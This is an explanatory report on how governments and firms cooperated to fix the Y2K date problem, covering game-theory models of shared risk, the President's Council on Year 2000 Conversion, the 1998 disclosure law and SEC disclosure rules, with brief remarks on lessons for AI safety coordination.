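# How governments and firms cooperate to prevent large-scale technology failures, from Y2K to AI

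## The date error of 2000 and the problem of shared systems

The Year 2000 problem, or Y2K, was an error in software and computer chips that stored years as two digits and so read 00 as 1900 instead of 2000. Programmers had written dates this way since the 1950s, and by the 1990s banks, power companies, telephone networks, hospitals and government offices all relied on systems that used two-digit years. From about 1996 until the end of 1999, governments and private firms searched for faulty systems and repaired, replaced or retired them, work known as remediation. Much of it depended on organisations telling each other about their faults and testing their connected systems together. There was no general breakdown when the new year began, and people have disagreed ever since about how much credit that cooperation deserves.

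Writers on technology still return to Y2K when they ask how to prevent failures in newer shared systems. Loeb (2026) does this for AI in *New Initials, Old Issues*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council that focuses mostly on how a cheap, ordinary technical choice becomes dangerous once infrastructure depends on it.

Loeb illustrates the date error with a person born in 1950. In 1999, a program that keeps only the last two digits of the year correctly calculates the person's age as 99 − 50 = 49. A year later, it calculates 00 − 50 = −50. The system might then carry on unaffected because nothing important used the result, accept −50 as a real age and write it into a database, or stop altogether. Loeb stresses that engineers could hardly predict which of these a given system would do, so somebody had to check each system. A wrong figure in a database was arguably the most awkward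 outcome, because staff notice a crash at once, while the error can pass from one firm's records to another's before anyone questions it.

### Why programmers kept two digits

Programmers shortened years to two digits because memory was expensive and the punch cards that held early business data had little room. Invention & Technology's *Why You Need To Understand Y2k* (1999) cites an estimate that dates took up as much as 3% of all computer data, so dropping the "19" saved about 1%. Over years of storage this saved a significant amount of money, and the magazine calls the choice rational. In COBOL, the main programming language of business, a four-digit year took only a few more keystrokes. Bob Bemer, who created the COBOL feature that sets the size of a data field, later remarked that programmers would have avoided the whole problem by writing "PIC 9999" for the year instead of "PIC 99".

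Standards were a large part of the reason the two-digit year outlived its original purpose. Time's *The History And The Hype* reports that IBM's dominance had made two digits the industry norm by the end of the 1960s. The US government followed. According to a timeline in Time, the White House ordered the National Bureau of Standards in 1967 to settle the matter, and the bureau kept the two-digit year under pressure from the Pentagon. The resulting 1968 federal standard set the date as a six-digit code, with a four-digit year as an extension for data that covered more than one century.

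Drafts from the period show that a four-digit default was available. American National Standards Committee X3's *Representation for Calendar Date for Machine-to-Machine Data Interchange*, out for public comment in January 1970, prescribed the last two digits of the year and reserved four for "certain applications". A draft from the International Organization for Standardization, which members were voting on that spring, prescribed four digits but allowed two where leaving out the century could cause no confusion.

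The earliest published warning was a footnote. Honeywell Computer Journal's *What's the Date?* (1971), which Loeb credits to Bemer, explained that the new American standard let users shorten the year to two digits or even one, and urged "extreme caution" in doing so for machine processing. In 1979 Bemer wrote more plainly that programs might fail "from ambiguity in the year 2000". Time reports that his warnings were ridiculed.

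Bemer's own papers show that even someone alert to the century problem had reason to write dates the way everyone else was going to write them. In July 1970, while at General Electric, he drafted an internal directive to convert the company's files to a common date order, with a machine format of YYMMDD, which gave the year only two digits. One of his stated reasons was that the federal government would eventually require that format in all files submitted to it. By 1985, changing course had already become harder. In *Computer bugs in the year 2000*, a post on an early internet discussion forum, Kendall (1985) observed that many COBOL programs with two-digit years had been running for so long that their owners had lost the source code.

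### Why one firm's repair did not protect it

Suppose a manufacturer in 1999 had found and fixed every date error in its own software. It still needed electricity, working telephones, a bank that could process its payroll, and suppliers whose dispatch systems handled dates correctly. It also took in data from all of them, and a wrong date in that data could corrupt a repaired database. The OECD's *The Year 2000* (1998), a draft report for the organisation's mostly wealthy member countries, made the same point about governments, which would still depend on power, telephone, transport and supply systems however well they prepared their own operations. A systemic failure is one that spreads because organisations depend on each other or share a component.

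The US Air Force ran into the same difficulty inside a single organisation. The National Academies' *Managing ICT Risk*, a chapter of a study of the Air Force's Y2K work, describes managers who collected statements from manufacturers that their parts were ready for 2000. These statements gave little assurance, because a part that was ready could still malfunction when it exchanged data with one that was not. The hardware maker QLogic warned customers that its products would not count as compliant if the rest of the computer was not. In a two-day test at Keesler Air Force Base in Mississippi, systems that had been certified as ready still produced date errors. Managers also tried to trace which outside systems their missions relied on, but found it hard to say where the list ended.

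The more sectors an economy needs to work at once, the more reliable each one must be. If 25 sectors must all work on the same day, and each independently has a 99% chance of doing so, the chance that all of them work is 0.99^25, or about 78%. Raising that to 99% would require each sector to reach about 99.96%. Sectors with a common weakness, however, tend to fail together, which raises the chance that nothing fails but makes the failures that do occur much worse.

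Economists call a public good "weakest-link" when the smallest contribution determines what everyone gets. In a chain, for example, any person responsible for a link can limit the strength of the whole. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) contrasts these goods with ordinary public goods, where contributions add up.

### Two reasons to leave a fault alone

A firm that depends on others may decline to repair its systems for either of two reasons, which call for different remedies. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, distinguishes the two reasons.

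In one example, two firms exchange data over a link that works only if both repair their systems. Repair costs each firm 4, and a working link is worth 10 to each. Each firm will repair if it trusts the other to do the same, so this is an assurance problem. In a second example, both firms use the same software package. Either can pay 4 to check part of it, and each check is worth 3 to each firm. This is a free-rider problem, because each firm gains by leaving the work to the other. The table shows what one firm gains in each case, minus the cost of any work it does.

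| | Partner does the work | Partner does not |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance problem: firm repairs | 6 | −4 |
| Assurance problem: firm does nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Free-rider problem: firm checks | 2 | −1 |
| Free-rider problem: firm does nothing | 3 | 0 |

In the assurance problem, a firm's decision depends on how likely it thinks its partner is to repair. If the partner will repair with probability p, repairing brings the firm 10p − 4 on average and doing nothing brings 0, so repairing is worthwhile once p reaches 40%. If the firm has ten independent partners and receives the 10 only when all of them repair, p¹⁰ must reach 40%, so each partner must be about 91% likely to repair. A firm that thought each partner was 85% likely to repair would put the chance of a working network at about 20% and would not repair. Ten firms could therefore all do nothing even if they all wanted the repair and could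 afford it.

Information can break this deadlock. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* shows that when participants in a weakest-link system act in turn, and each sees what the previous one did, only the best outcome is stable. In the table, a firm that sees its partner's finished repair gets 6 if it also repairs and 0 if it doesn't. The partner knows this in advance, so it has good reason to go first.

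The news has to be believable, though. The National Academies study notes that component makers had a stake in their own readiness statements, since declaring an old product unready could help sell a new one. Even an honest report that a partner is running late may push a firm's estimate below 40% and lead it to give up on a link that both sides still wanted, which is a reason to pair disclosure with help for whoever is behind.

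None of this helps with the free-rider problem. If a firm learns that its partner has done the checking, it gets 2 by checking too and 3 by doing nothing. If it learns that the partner has done nothing, it gets −1 by checking and 0 by doing nothing. Neglect is better by 1 in both cases, although both firms would rather both check than neither. Varian finds that openness can even make matters worse where efforts add up. When participants move one after another, reliability stays the same or falls, because whoever moves first can do nothing and leave the job to the rest. Changing the payoffs would change the decision, and in the table any fine for neglect or subsidy for checking above 1 is enough.

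In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2002) built a model in which either problem can appear, depending on the price of protection. Their main case is two airlines that transfer luggage to each other. In their illustrative numbers, a bomb costs an airline 1,000 and screening costs 185. An airline that does not screen its own bags faces a 20% chance of a bomb, and a 10% chance of receiving one from the other airline if that airline does not screen. If the other airline screens, screening removes an expected loss of 200, which is more than it costs. If the other does not, the risk from transferred bags remains and screening reduces the expected loss by only 180, which is less than it costs. So either both airlines screen, at a cost of 185 each, or neither does, at an expected loss of 280 each.

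In the same example, the problem the airlines face depends on the price of screening. Below 180, each airline screens whatever the other does, and nobody needs to organise anything. Between 180 and 200, they face the assurance problem. From 200 to 280, they have a free-rider problem, since each does better by not screening even though both would gain if both screened. Above 280, screening is not worthwhile even if both do it. This suggests that cooperation can also help by lowering the price, which the simple table does not show. If firms share tools and test results, and the price of protection falls from 240 to 190, they need only trust instead of enforcement, and at 170 they would need neither.

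In this model, computer networks are harder to secure than airline luggage. Kunreuther and Heal note that a bomb explodes only once, while a virus can damage every machine it reaches. A wrong date that travels between databases behaves more like the virus. If the airline figures are applied to a network, protection is worth up to 200 to an owner whose neighbours are all secure, but only about 70 to one with ten unprotected neighbours. The incentive to invest in protection falls towards zero as the number of unprotected machines grows.

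Kunreuther and Heal consider fines, subsidies and regulation as responses. If screening costs 240, a fine just above 60 would make an airline screen even if its rival did not. Liability for damage to others could also work in principle, but it requires proving where the damage began, which can be difficult. Investigators needed months to establish that the bomb which destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 had started in Malta and changed planes in Frankfurt. A bad date that had passed through several companies' records might be no easier to trace. Kunreuther and Heal also suggest that an airline trade association, rather than a government, could have told its members to refuse bags from any carrier that did not screen. A later paper, *Modeling interdependent risks* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2007), examines how a small coalition can tip everyone else into protecting themselves, so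 that an organiser would not have to persuade each firm separately.

Some evidence suggests that firms would manage much of this unaided. Hirshleifer concluded that people undersupply weakest-link goods much less than ordinary public goods, because anyone who slacks also reduces their own benefit. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* and found the least free riding where the weakest link set the result. In Varian's model, identical participants in a weakest-link system choose the level of effort that is best for the group, however many there are.

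Real firms have different costs, however, and Varian shows that the participant with the highest cost then determines the reliability of the whole system. Adding members makes such a system less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include someone for whom repairs are very expensive. In 1998 the OECD was most worried about health care, small businesses and some parts of government. A large bank that depends on a small, struggling supplier may protect itself most cheaply by helping to pay for the supplier's repairs.

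Most real cases involve both problems. Mengesha, in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2026), finds both in preparations for serious AI accidents, where the companies that pay for readiness share its benefits with everyone else, and uncertainty about how others will respond makes each company less willing to act.

### Three strengths of one claim

People commonly conclude from Y2K that government and private firms must cooperate to prevent failures of this kind. Testing that claim requires a definition of cooperation. If the term included buying a repaired program from its maker, everybody would be cooperating and no evidence could count against the claim. Here it covers organised disclosure, joint testing, and shared rules or funding that involve both public bodies and companies. Even with this definition, the claim has three versions that differ in strength.

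The strongest version of the claim is that the failure will happen unless governments and firms cooperate. The OECD draft went nearly this far when it called stronger cooperation between countries "essential". A single country or industry that had the same exposure, organised very little and came through unharmed would disprove this version. However, a country that did little itself might have run on software that foreign suppliers had already repaired, in which case it benefited from other people's cooperation and would not count as a counterexample. The theory gives some reason to expect counterexamples, since protection can be cheap enough to pay for itself even when nobody else invests in it, as screening does in the airline example when it costs less than 180.

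Close cooperation between government and industry may not be enough to deal with the danger. All 25 sectors could cooperate fully and each reach 99%, and there would still be a 22% chance that something fails. Few people would openly argue that cooperation is sufficient, but a policy that consists only of setting up a joint council comes close to assuming it. Stronger evidence against that assumption would be a case where a regulator and a company worked closely together and a fatal fault still got through, especially if their closeness was part of the reason.

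The modest version of the claim is that cooperation makes success more likely and less expensive. No single case can refute this. Testing it requires comparing places with similar technology but different amounts of organised effort, and it would count against the claim if those that organised less had no more failures and spent less money. One part of the claim can also be true without the other, because a joint programme may reduce the risk slightly at enormous cost. A quiet 1 January 2000 would be expected whether the repairs had worked or the danger had been small all along, so it does not settle the matter by itself.

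## The President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion

American government agencies had been repairing date errors for years before anyone took charge of the national effort. In February 1998, with 22 months left, President Bill Clinton created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion and chose John Koskinen, a former deputy director of the White House budget office, to run it. Koskinen had no power to make a company repair anything. He paired federal agencies with trade associations, asked how far each industry's repairs had progressed, and published the answers. Several Council members were regulators with powers of their own over companies, so the Council was not a pure test of how much a government can achieve by asking.

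### Two years of requests

Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan of New York made an early request for a coordinator. John Westergaard, a publisher of investment research, had learned of the date error in December 1995 from an entrepreneur who was looking for capital, and he told Moynihan, an old friend. Moynihan asked the Congressional Research Service for a study, which confirmed Westergaard's concerns within a few months. In July 1996, Moynihan wrote to Clinton recommending a "czar" to direct federal repairs on the model of the Manhattan Project.

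At a July 1998 hearing, Westergaard described what followed (Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, *International Banking & Finance*, 1998). The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, sent a reply in November that he called perfunctory. In December he and Moynihan met Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, whose department was then budgeting about $75 million for the work. By the time of the hearing, Rubin put the figure at $1.4 billion, excluding the Internal Revenue Service, according to Senator Robert Bennett of Utah.

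GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), a review by Congress's audit agency, also concluded that the federal government was slow at first. One might discount Westergaard's harsh view of the White House on its own, because he ran a daily web magazine about Y2K and told the same hearing that a worldwide recession was coming. The Social Security Administration, one of the exceptions, had started in 1989 because it calculates benefits many years ahead and so ran into the year 2000 early.

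Representative Stephen Horn of California held the first congressional hearing on Y2K in April 1996, and his subcommittee began grading agencies on report cards. Bennett came to the issue through banking. According to the Special Committee's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, he and a colleague wrote to six financial regulators in early 1997 to ask about their preparations, and some of the replies showed little more than a general awareness of the problem. In November 1997 he asked Clinton to appoint a coordinator to oversee federal repairs and start joint work with industry, and Clinton signed the order three months later. Bennett's subcommittee still had trouble reaching industries outside finance, so in April 1998 the Senate voted unanimously to create the Special Committee, with Bennett as chairman.

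### What the chair could and could not do

Clinton's order, *Year 2000 Conversion* (White House, 1998), made the chair an Assistant to the President. He was to oversee the agencies' work, speak for the government on Y2K, coordinate policy with the states, and "promote appropriate Federal roles" in the private sector. He and the director of OMB had to report to Clinton at least once a quarter. Agency heads had to make Y2K their highest priority, supply the staff and information the chair requested, and send the Council a representative with the authority to commit the agency's resources.

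The order gave the Council no power to inspect, fine or direct private companies. It also set aside no money for the Council, which had to draw its people and resources from the agencies. Koskinen's influence over those agencies depended on his access to the president and on the willingness of agency heads to help.

The computer industry welcomed the Council but was unsure of its authority. Hayes (1998), in *Year 2000 Council Gets Thumbs-Up from Industry*, reported that the Information Technology Association of America, a trade group that had lobbied for White House involvement, could not tell how much power Koskinen would have. Officials in government and industry expected success to depend on his "bully pulpit", his ability to make senior managers take the problem seriously. They also had reason to worry about the time left, because the Air Force had just discovered hundreds more systems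 that needed repair and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was about nine months behind schedule.

Koskinen could not release funds either. In the summer of 1998, House members argued over whether emergency money for Y2K required matching cuts elsewhere. In the White House's *Press Briefing by John Koskinen* (1998), he said that he did not mind how Congress provided the money, but that some agencies might miss their deadlines without it by 1 October. He estimated the total federal cost at $5 billion. It eventually passed $8 billion, and Congress appropriated $3.35 billion in emergency funds to help cover it.

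### Pairing agencies with trade associations

Koskinen (2020) described how he assembled the Council. He visited each cabinet secretary and agency head and told them they could send anyone who knew the agency broadly and could make decisions on the spot, because there was no time to check with headquarters. He also invited the independent regulators, which usually keep their distance from White House initiatives. The Federal Reserve, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission joined.

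At an early meeting, the Council's members spent an afternoon listing the areas outside the federal government where computer failures would cause serious trouble for the country. They quickly named electricity, telecommunications, finance and transport, and ended with 25 areas, including drug companies, chemical plants, water treatment, and state and local government. GAO helped shape this approach by recommending in April 1998 that the Council organise its work by sector.

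For each area, a federal agency then formed a working group with the industry's national associations. The table shows some of the pairs listed in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem.

| Sector | Industry body | Federal lead |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power | North American Electric Reliability Council | Department of Energy |
| Oil | American Petroleum Institute | Department of Energy |
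| Airlines | Air Transport Association | Department of Transportation |
| Securities | Securities Industry Association | Securities and Exchange Commission |
| Drugs | National Pharmaceutical Alliance | Department of Health and Human Services |
| Retail | National Retail Federation | Information Coordination Center |

Many of the associations resisted at first. They told Koskinen that they wrote policy papers and lobbied but never organised operations, and he had to convince them that the government wanted to help, not give orders. Firms were also used to competing. In its final report, *The Journey to Y2K* (March 2000), which GAO summarises, the Council recalled that working together had been "difficult, if not inconceivable" for many companies. Their lawyers feared antitrust charges and lawsuits over inaccurate statements until a law passed in October 1998 reduced both risks.

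Once an association agreed, it surveyed its members and reported the results to the working group, and the Council published a summary. GAO counted more than 250 partner organisations. By December 1998 the Council had about 40 members and met monthly, but its executive director, Janet Abrams, said it had so far spent most of its time making organisations aware of the problem.

Useful findings also went back to the firms. In *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000), an interview published by the State Department, Koskinen gave the example of lifts, which many people had expected to fail. About a year of testing showed they would not, so companies that started late did not need to check theirs. In mid-1999 the Chemical Manufacturers Association and the Environmental Protection Agency issued a brochure that listed the few systems in a chemical plant that were at risk and explained how to fix them, which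 could save a small producer months of investigation. This kind of cooperation lowers the cost of protection, as in the airline example, and it works even on firms that do not care about their neighbours.

### Publishing the results

Public pressure was easiest to apply to the federal agencies. OMB sorted them into three tiers in its published quarterly reports, and in mid-1998 six were in the worst tier: the Departments of Defense, Health and Human Services, Education, Transportation and Energy, and the Agency for International Development. Koskinen announced he would attend the monthly management meetings of all six. He told reporters he had no "great new insights" to offer the agencies, but he could make sure nothing else got in the way of the repairs.

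Congress agreed to postpone several provisions of a tax reform, and the agency that ran Medicare, the public health insurance scheme for older people, announced that it would put off some changes required by a budget act. The programmers at the tax service and Medicare who would have made these changes were needed for Y2K repairs. The FAA also deferred upgrades it had wanted to make. A coordinator without formal powers could help because the agencies already had people who could do the repairs but had given them too many other tasks.

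Koskinen used embarrassment to influence state governments. He had the National Governors Association invite every state to send its Y2K coordinator to a meeting, expecting that a governor without one would quickly appoint somebody. He advised governors and company presidents that they did not need to understand the problem, only to ask at every senior meeting how the work was going.

From January 1999 the Council published quarterly assessments of each sector, based on industry surveys. The oil and gas industry worried that the public would panic on reading that it was only 40% finished with its Y2K work. Koskinen answered that people would trust an industry that admitted this, because an industry that meant to lie would claim to be done. Individual companies' answers stayed confidential. The published figures could embarrass an industry, and a company could see privately that it had fallen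 behind its peers, but customers could not tell from them which companies were behind.

Another objection is that firms assessed their own readiness. The Co-Intelligence Institute's *The President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion*, an activist group's summary of Abrams's remarks, complained that the Council was vague about its methods and probably inspected nobody directly. Koskinen replied in testimony of November 1999, reproduced in International Information Programs' *Y2K Council Chairman Koskinen on Year-end Preparations* (1999). He argued that if firms had been free to report whatever they liked, they would all have claimed full readiness long before, but many had admitted that they were late. He added that most organisations had independent reviewers for their test results, and that government audits of selected electricity companies had found no major discrepancies.

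His argument is persuasive for the early surveys but weaker for the last ones, when firms that had not finished the work had more reason to claim they had. For that later period, the audits are better evidence. Britain relied more heavily on outside checks. Action 2000, which the British government set up in 1997 to lead the work there, could not compel private firms either, but it published ratings of essential services based on independent assessments.

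Congress also applied pressure. Its committees held more than 100 hearings on Y2K in four years, 35 of them before the Special Committee. The Special Committee also wrote hundreds of letters to companies and public bodies, which it believed helped move responsibility from technical staff to top management. The Department of Energy told GAO that Horn's report cards had caught the attention of its senior managers.

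### The Information Coordination Center

The Council also needed to learn quickly what was failing when the date changed. In April 1999 it announced that Peter Kind would head an Information Coordination Center, and Clinton formally created the centre in June through the White House's *Amendment to Executive Order 13073, Year 2000 Conversion* (1999). The centre sat within the General Services Administration, the agency that manages federal buildings and purchasing. About 175 to 200 people worked there over the new year, most of them administrative staff, officials on loan from other agencies, and contractors who ran the data systems.

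*Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (Willemssen, 2000), testimony by a GAO director whose staff watched the centre at work, gives the fullest account of how it operated. Federal agencies, states and industry bodies logged in to a shared reporting system twice a day from 28 December to 7 January, and whenever their situation changed significantly. Each rated itself green if operations were normal, yellow if an incident had reduced its capacity or service, and red if the reduction was significant. The centre presumed a sector to be green unless somebody reported an incident that might affect it.

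The Information Coordination Center collected information through existing channels wherever possible. About 750 localities in 37 states and territories filed reports, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency contacted any state that had not. Eleven industry organisations acted as information centres for their sectors. Representatives of the electricity, gas and oil industries sat alongside federal staff in the energy department's operations centre. Officials at the Information Coordination Center read the reports, compared them with the news, and inquired about anything that looked serious. When a website claimed that a hospital's dispensing system had failed, a health official asked the Food and Drug Administration to investigate, and it found the claim was false.

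The Senate committee noted that the centre had started late and that the reporting system had run into problems during an exercise in December 1999. It still judged that the centre had done its job, and Willemssen found that reporting generally worked as expected. The committee also thought, plausibly, that the senior officials on site would have been valuable in a crisis, but no sector suffered a serious national failure, so nobody learned whether the centre could have helped to manage one.

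The ratings could also miss smaller faults. A company that corrected a billing error within an hour could stay green without reporting it. Agencies and firms could describe such faults in a remarks section, but the centre's director called their use of it "mixed". Koskinen said on 3 January that some private companies were probably having glitches and not reporting them. The government could not force them to report. The colours are therefore good evidence that essential services kept running, but poor evidence of how many date errors occurred.

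### How much the regulators contributed

Koskinen argues that only the federal government could lead such an effort, but that it needed a working partnership with industry to succeed. GAO largely agreed, crediting Congress, the administration, the states and private firms. The best figure supporting this view is OMB's estimate of the share of critical systems that were ready at the 24 largest federal agencies, which rose from 21% in May 1997 to 99.9% in December 1999. However, OMB began its quarterly reports nine months before Clinton created the Council, and Horn's hearings began even earlier, so some of the improvement would surely have come without Koskinen.

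A year of persuasion had left large gaps in the private sector. The Special Committee reported in February 1999 that company boards still commonly regarded Y2K as a technical matter that did not need their attention, and that there was no national plan to keep critical infrastructure running. GAO had recommended in April 1998 that the government set priorities and name lead agencies for them, but OMB did not name lead agencies for the most important federal programmes until March 1999.

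The alternative view is that most of the pressure on firms came from existing regulators. The Senate committee concluded that there had been no time for new top-down regulation, and that such regulation was practical only in industries that were already highly regulated, such as finance. Bank examiners could demand repairs and punish banks that neglected them, regardless of Koskinen's powers. His figures from November 1999 fit this view well. He reported that 99.6% of banks and 99% of the electricity supply were ready, and expected failures in sectors where many organisations had started late or were waiting to see what happened. After the new year, he told the press that most of the businesses still at risk had five or fewer employees.

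Banks were more closely regulated than five-person businesses, but they also had more money, more programmers and far more to lose, and many had begun work before any examiner told them to. The chemical brochure suggests that information was sometimes enough to get firms to act even when nobody supervised them closely. The Council most likely did well with organisations that wanted to act but lacked facts, staff time or a senior manager's attention, and depended on regulators to move those that would otherwise have refused. A coordinator with the same powers should expect a worse result in an industry without regulators.

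Medicare illustrates the limits of persuasion. The agency that ran it wrote directly to about 1.2 million doctors, hospitals and other providers for the first time. Even so, by mid-February 2000 its contractors had received at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099, and the agency traced most of them to providers that had not upgraded their systems. The contractors returned the claims, which kept the wrong dates from spreading but delayed payment to the providers.

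## The 1998 law that protected disclosure

In early 1998, a manufacturer had a legal reason not to tell customers whether its products would work in 2000. Customers could sue if it called a product ready and the product then failed, and if it admitted a fault, they could use the admission as evidence in court. Several industries told the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem that fear of such lawsuits was keeping them from sharing information that would have helped others with their repairs. Competitors who might have compared fixes also worried that a court might treat a joint repair effort as a violation of antitrust law, which bars them from agreeing to limit competition.

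Congress responded with the *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act* (1998), which President Clinton signed on 19 October. In his *Statement on Signing the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act*, Clinton (1998) expected it to encourage companies to share their experience, but stressed that it would not affect liability for systems that failed. Some members of Congress had proposed much broader limits on Y2K lawsuits. According to the legal publisher FindLaw, the bill that passed had the more modest aim of protecting what companies said.

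### What a plaintiff had to prove

The Act defined two similar-sounding terms. A "year 2000 statement" was almost anything one party told another about date readiness, including test results, timetables and comments on somebody else's product. A "year 2000 readiness disclosure" was a written statement about the issuer's own systems, products or services that carried that label, which gave it extra protection.

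| | Year 2000 statement | Year 2000 readiness disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Spoken or written | Written and labelled |
| If it proves false | Plaintiff must show knowledge, intent to deceive or recklessness | Same |
| If it admits a fault | Plaintiff can use it as evidence of the fault | Plaintiff generally cannot |
| When made | 14 July 1998 to 14 July 2001 | 19 October 1998 to 14 July 2001 |

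Suppose a pump maker writes to a water utility in January 1999 that its pump controller is safe. A year later the controller reads 00 as 1900 and shuts the pump down, and the utility sues over the letter. Ordinarily, the utility might win by showing that the maker had probably been careless. The Act required "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that the statement was material and that the maker knew it was false, meant to deceive, or showed reckless disregard for its accuracy. The maker would probably not be liable for the letter if an engineer had honestly misread a test report, but a court might well find recklessness if nobody had tested the controller.

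The utility might also argue that the letter had become part of its contract, as a promise that the pump would work. The Act blocked this argument unless both sides had agreed to the change in writing, the contract allowed for it, or the maker had made the statement when the contract was formed. The utility could still sue over the broken pump under its original contract or warranty.

Labelling the letter would make little difference here, because the utility wants to show that the letter was false. If the maker had instead written that the controller had failed its tests, the label would matter, because the utility could not use a labelled letter to prove that fault. It would have to test the controller or find other records. FindLaw's *President Clinton Signs Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act* warned companies that a plaintiff could still obtain an unlabelled document with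 the same contents and use it against them.

Even a labelled admission could be used against the maker. A judge could lift the protection if the maker had acted in bad faith or committed fraud. The utility could also use the letter to claim that the maker had announced it would break its contract. Another legal analysis, FindLaw's *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act*, argued that this gave a determined opponent ample opportunity to sue, since a customer could demand an assurance that the product would work and go to court when none came.

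The Act also protected people who passed information on. If a water industry association repeated the pump maker's letter to its members, it was not liable for errors in the letter as long as it said it had not checked the contents, or named the source and made clear that the information was not its own. It lost that protection if it knew the letter was false or if it meant to deceive. This suited the Council, which relied on trade associations.

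If the pump maker discovered its mistake in mid-1999, it could post a warning on its Y2K website, and a court would usually accept that as adequate notice to customers. This notice rule did not apply to lawsuits over personal injury or serious physical damage to property. The Act also did not protect claims sellers made to consumers in advertisements. Firms that sold Y2K repairs lost the Act's protection for their sales claims unless they warned buyers that the Act might reduce the buyers' legal rights.

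### Competitors and government questionnaires

The antitrust exemption covered agreements and other conduct whose only purpose was to prevent date failures or share information that would help prevent them. Two pump makers, for example, could jointly test a chip they both used and publish the results, but they could not use this cooperation to fix prices or output or divide up customers. The Act also required courts to read the exemption narrowly.

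The antitrust exemption may not have changed the law much. Clinton noted that the Justice Department had already said competitors would not break antitrust law just by sharing Y2K solutions. The department had also indicated in letters to industry groups that it would not object to surveys of suppliers or exchanges of test results. The exemption still gave companies more certainty, which could matter a great deal to cautious lawyers. AI developers that want to compare safety tests have raised similar antitrust questions.

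The exemption also did not cover agreements to boycott anyone, which were the strongest form of private punishment and stayed under ordinary antitrust law. Kunreuther and Heal's idea of an airline association that tells members to refuse bags from carriers without screening would therefore have been legally risky to apply to Y2K. The law made it easier for utilities to learn that a pump maker was unready, and each utility could then decide to stop buying from it. If the utilities agreed to stop together, they could not rely on the exemption.

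Federal agencies could also issue a special Y2K questionnaire, or have a trade association do it for them. Unless the company consented, its answers were exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. The agency could not pass them to outsiders, and nobody could use them in a civil lawsuit. An agency could still obtain and use the same facts through its normal legal powers. The pump maker could therefore tell the government how many faulty controllers it had sold without giving the utility's lawyers a list. But the utility might not learn that its own controller was faulty.

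Congress limited these provisions to the date problem and made them temporary. The antitrust exemption and the period for making protected statements both ran until July 2001, but statements made in time kept their protection in later lawsuits. Companies could also relabel written statements going back to January 1996 as protected if they notified the recipients within 45 days of the Act's enactment. Recipients could object if they had already relied on a statement and the change would harm them.

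### What the securities regulator demanded

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, could require disclosure instead of encouraging it. In November 1997, Senator Bennett introduced a bill that would make the SEC demand more Y2K information from listed companies. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem reported that the threat of the bill led the SEC to redouble its efforts. According to ESJ's *Countdown to Year 2000* (1998), 30% of the company reports in one review did not mention the year 2000 at all.

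The SEC's *Statement of the Commission Regarding Disclosure of Year 2000 Issues and Consequences* (July 1998) explained what existing reporting rules required. A listed company had to discuss Y2K if it had not finished assessing its systems, or if the effects, ignoring any repairs, would be material to its business. It had to describe its readiness, costs, backup plans and the worst case that was reasonably likely. It also had to assume it would not be ready unless it had clear evidence otherwise. In August the SEC's chairman, Arthur Levitt, wrote to more than 9,000 companies about the guidance.

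Brokerage firms faced stricter rules and had to file a form describing their Y2K work by 31 August 1998. On 20 October, the day after Clinton signed the disclosure law, the SEC (1998) announced charges against 37 firms that had failed to file all or part of the form. Nineteen settled and paid fines of $5,000 to $25,000, totaling $235,000. The brokers' own regulatory body brought 59 more cases over late forms. Most of the firms were small, so the fines probably mattered mainly as a warning to others.

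Unlike the industry totals the Council published, the forms named each firm, and customers could read them. The SEC later put more than 13,000 reports from brokers, investment advisers and others online, according to FindLaw's *SEC Posts Searchable Y2K Database On Website*. It also had independent accountants follow a set list of checks on brokers' Y2K work, but the checks were not meant to guarantee that a firm would be ready.

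In 1999 the SEC proposed requiring brokers to stop doing business if they could not fix serious Y2K faults in time. It later set a target date of 31 August and a final deadline of 15 November for firms that missed it. *Disclosure Documents Indicate All Broker Dealers and Non-Bank Transfer Agents Ready* (1999) lists 23 brokers and one transfer agent, a firm that keeps share records, that had reported being late in August but had since certified that they were ready. A certificate is weaker evidence than a test, but the SEC at least knew which firms to watch and could punish those that did not answer.

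### Whether companies disclosed more

The best figures come from an SEC staff report (1999). The staff compared 349 companies that had mentioned Y2K, using their annual reports for 1997 and their quarterly reports for September 1998, which followed the new guidance. The table shows how many companies covered each of several main topics.

| Topic | Annual report, 1997 | Quarterly report, September 1998 |
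|---|---|---|
| Expected dates for finishing repairs | 6% | 74% |
| Exposure to other firms' failures | 32% | 87% |
| Worst-case scenario | 0% | 68% |
| Future repair costs | 19% | 60% |
| Backup plans | 0% | 59% |

Some of this increase would have happened anyway, because companies knew more about their systems by late 1998. The sample also left out companies that still said nothing, and SEC staff sent 973 letters asking such companies to explain themselves or amend their reports. But the guidance very likely had a large effect, because no company in the sample had described a worst case or a backup plan in its annual report, and most did so after the SEC specifically asked for this information.

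The 1998 Act contributed little to these figures. The September quarter ended before Clinton signed it, and the Act did not protect statements in SEC filings against lawsuits under securities law. The SEC pointed companies to a different safe harbour in a 1995 law, which protected forecasts that came with meaningful warnings.

There is less evidence about voluntary disclosure, and the early signs were poor. In February 1999, four months after the Act, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem complained of "bare-bones disclosure" and said industries had kept many survey results from the public and the committee. The committee also found almost no figures on readiness in the Council's first quarterly assessment. By November, Koskinen could give precise figures for banks and electricity. Companies had more protection by then, but they had also finished more repairs and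 had better news to report, so the improvement does not show that the Act worked.

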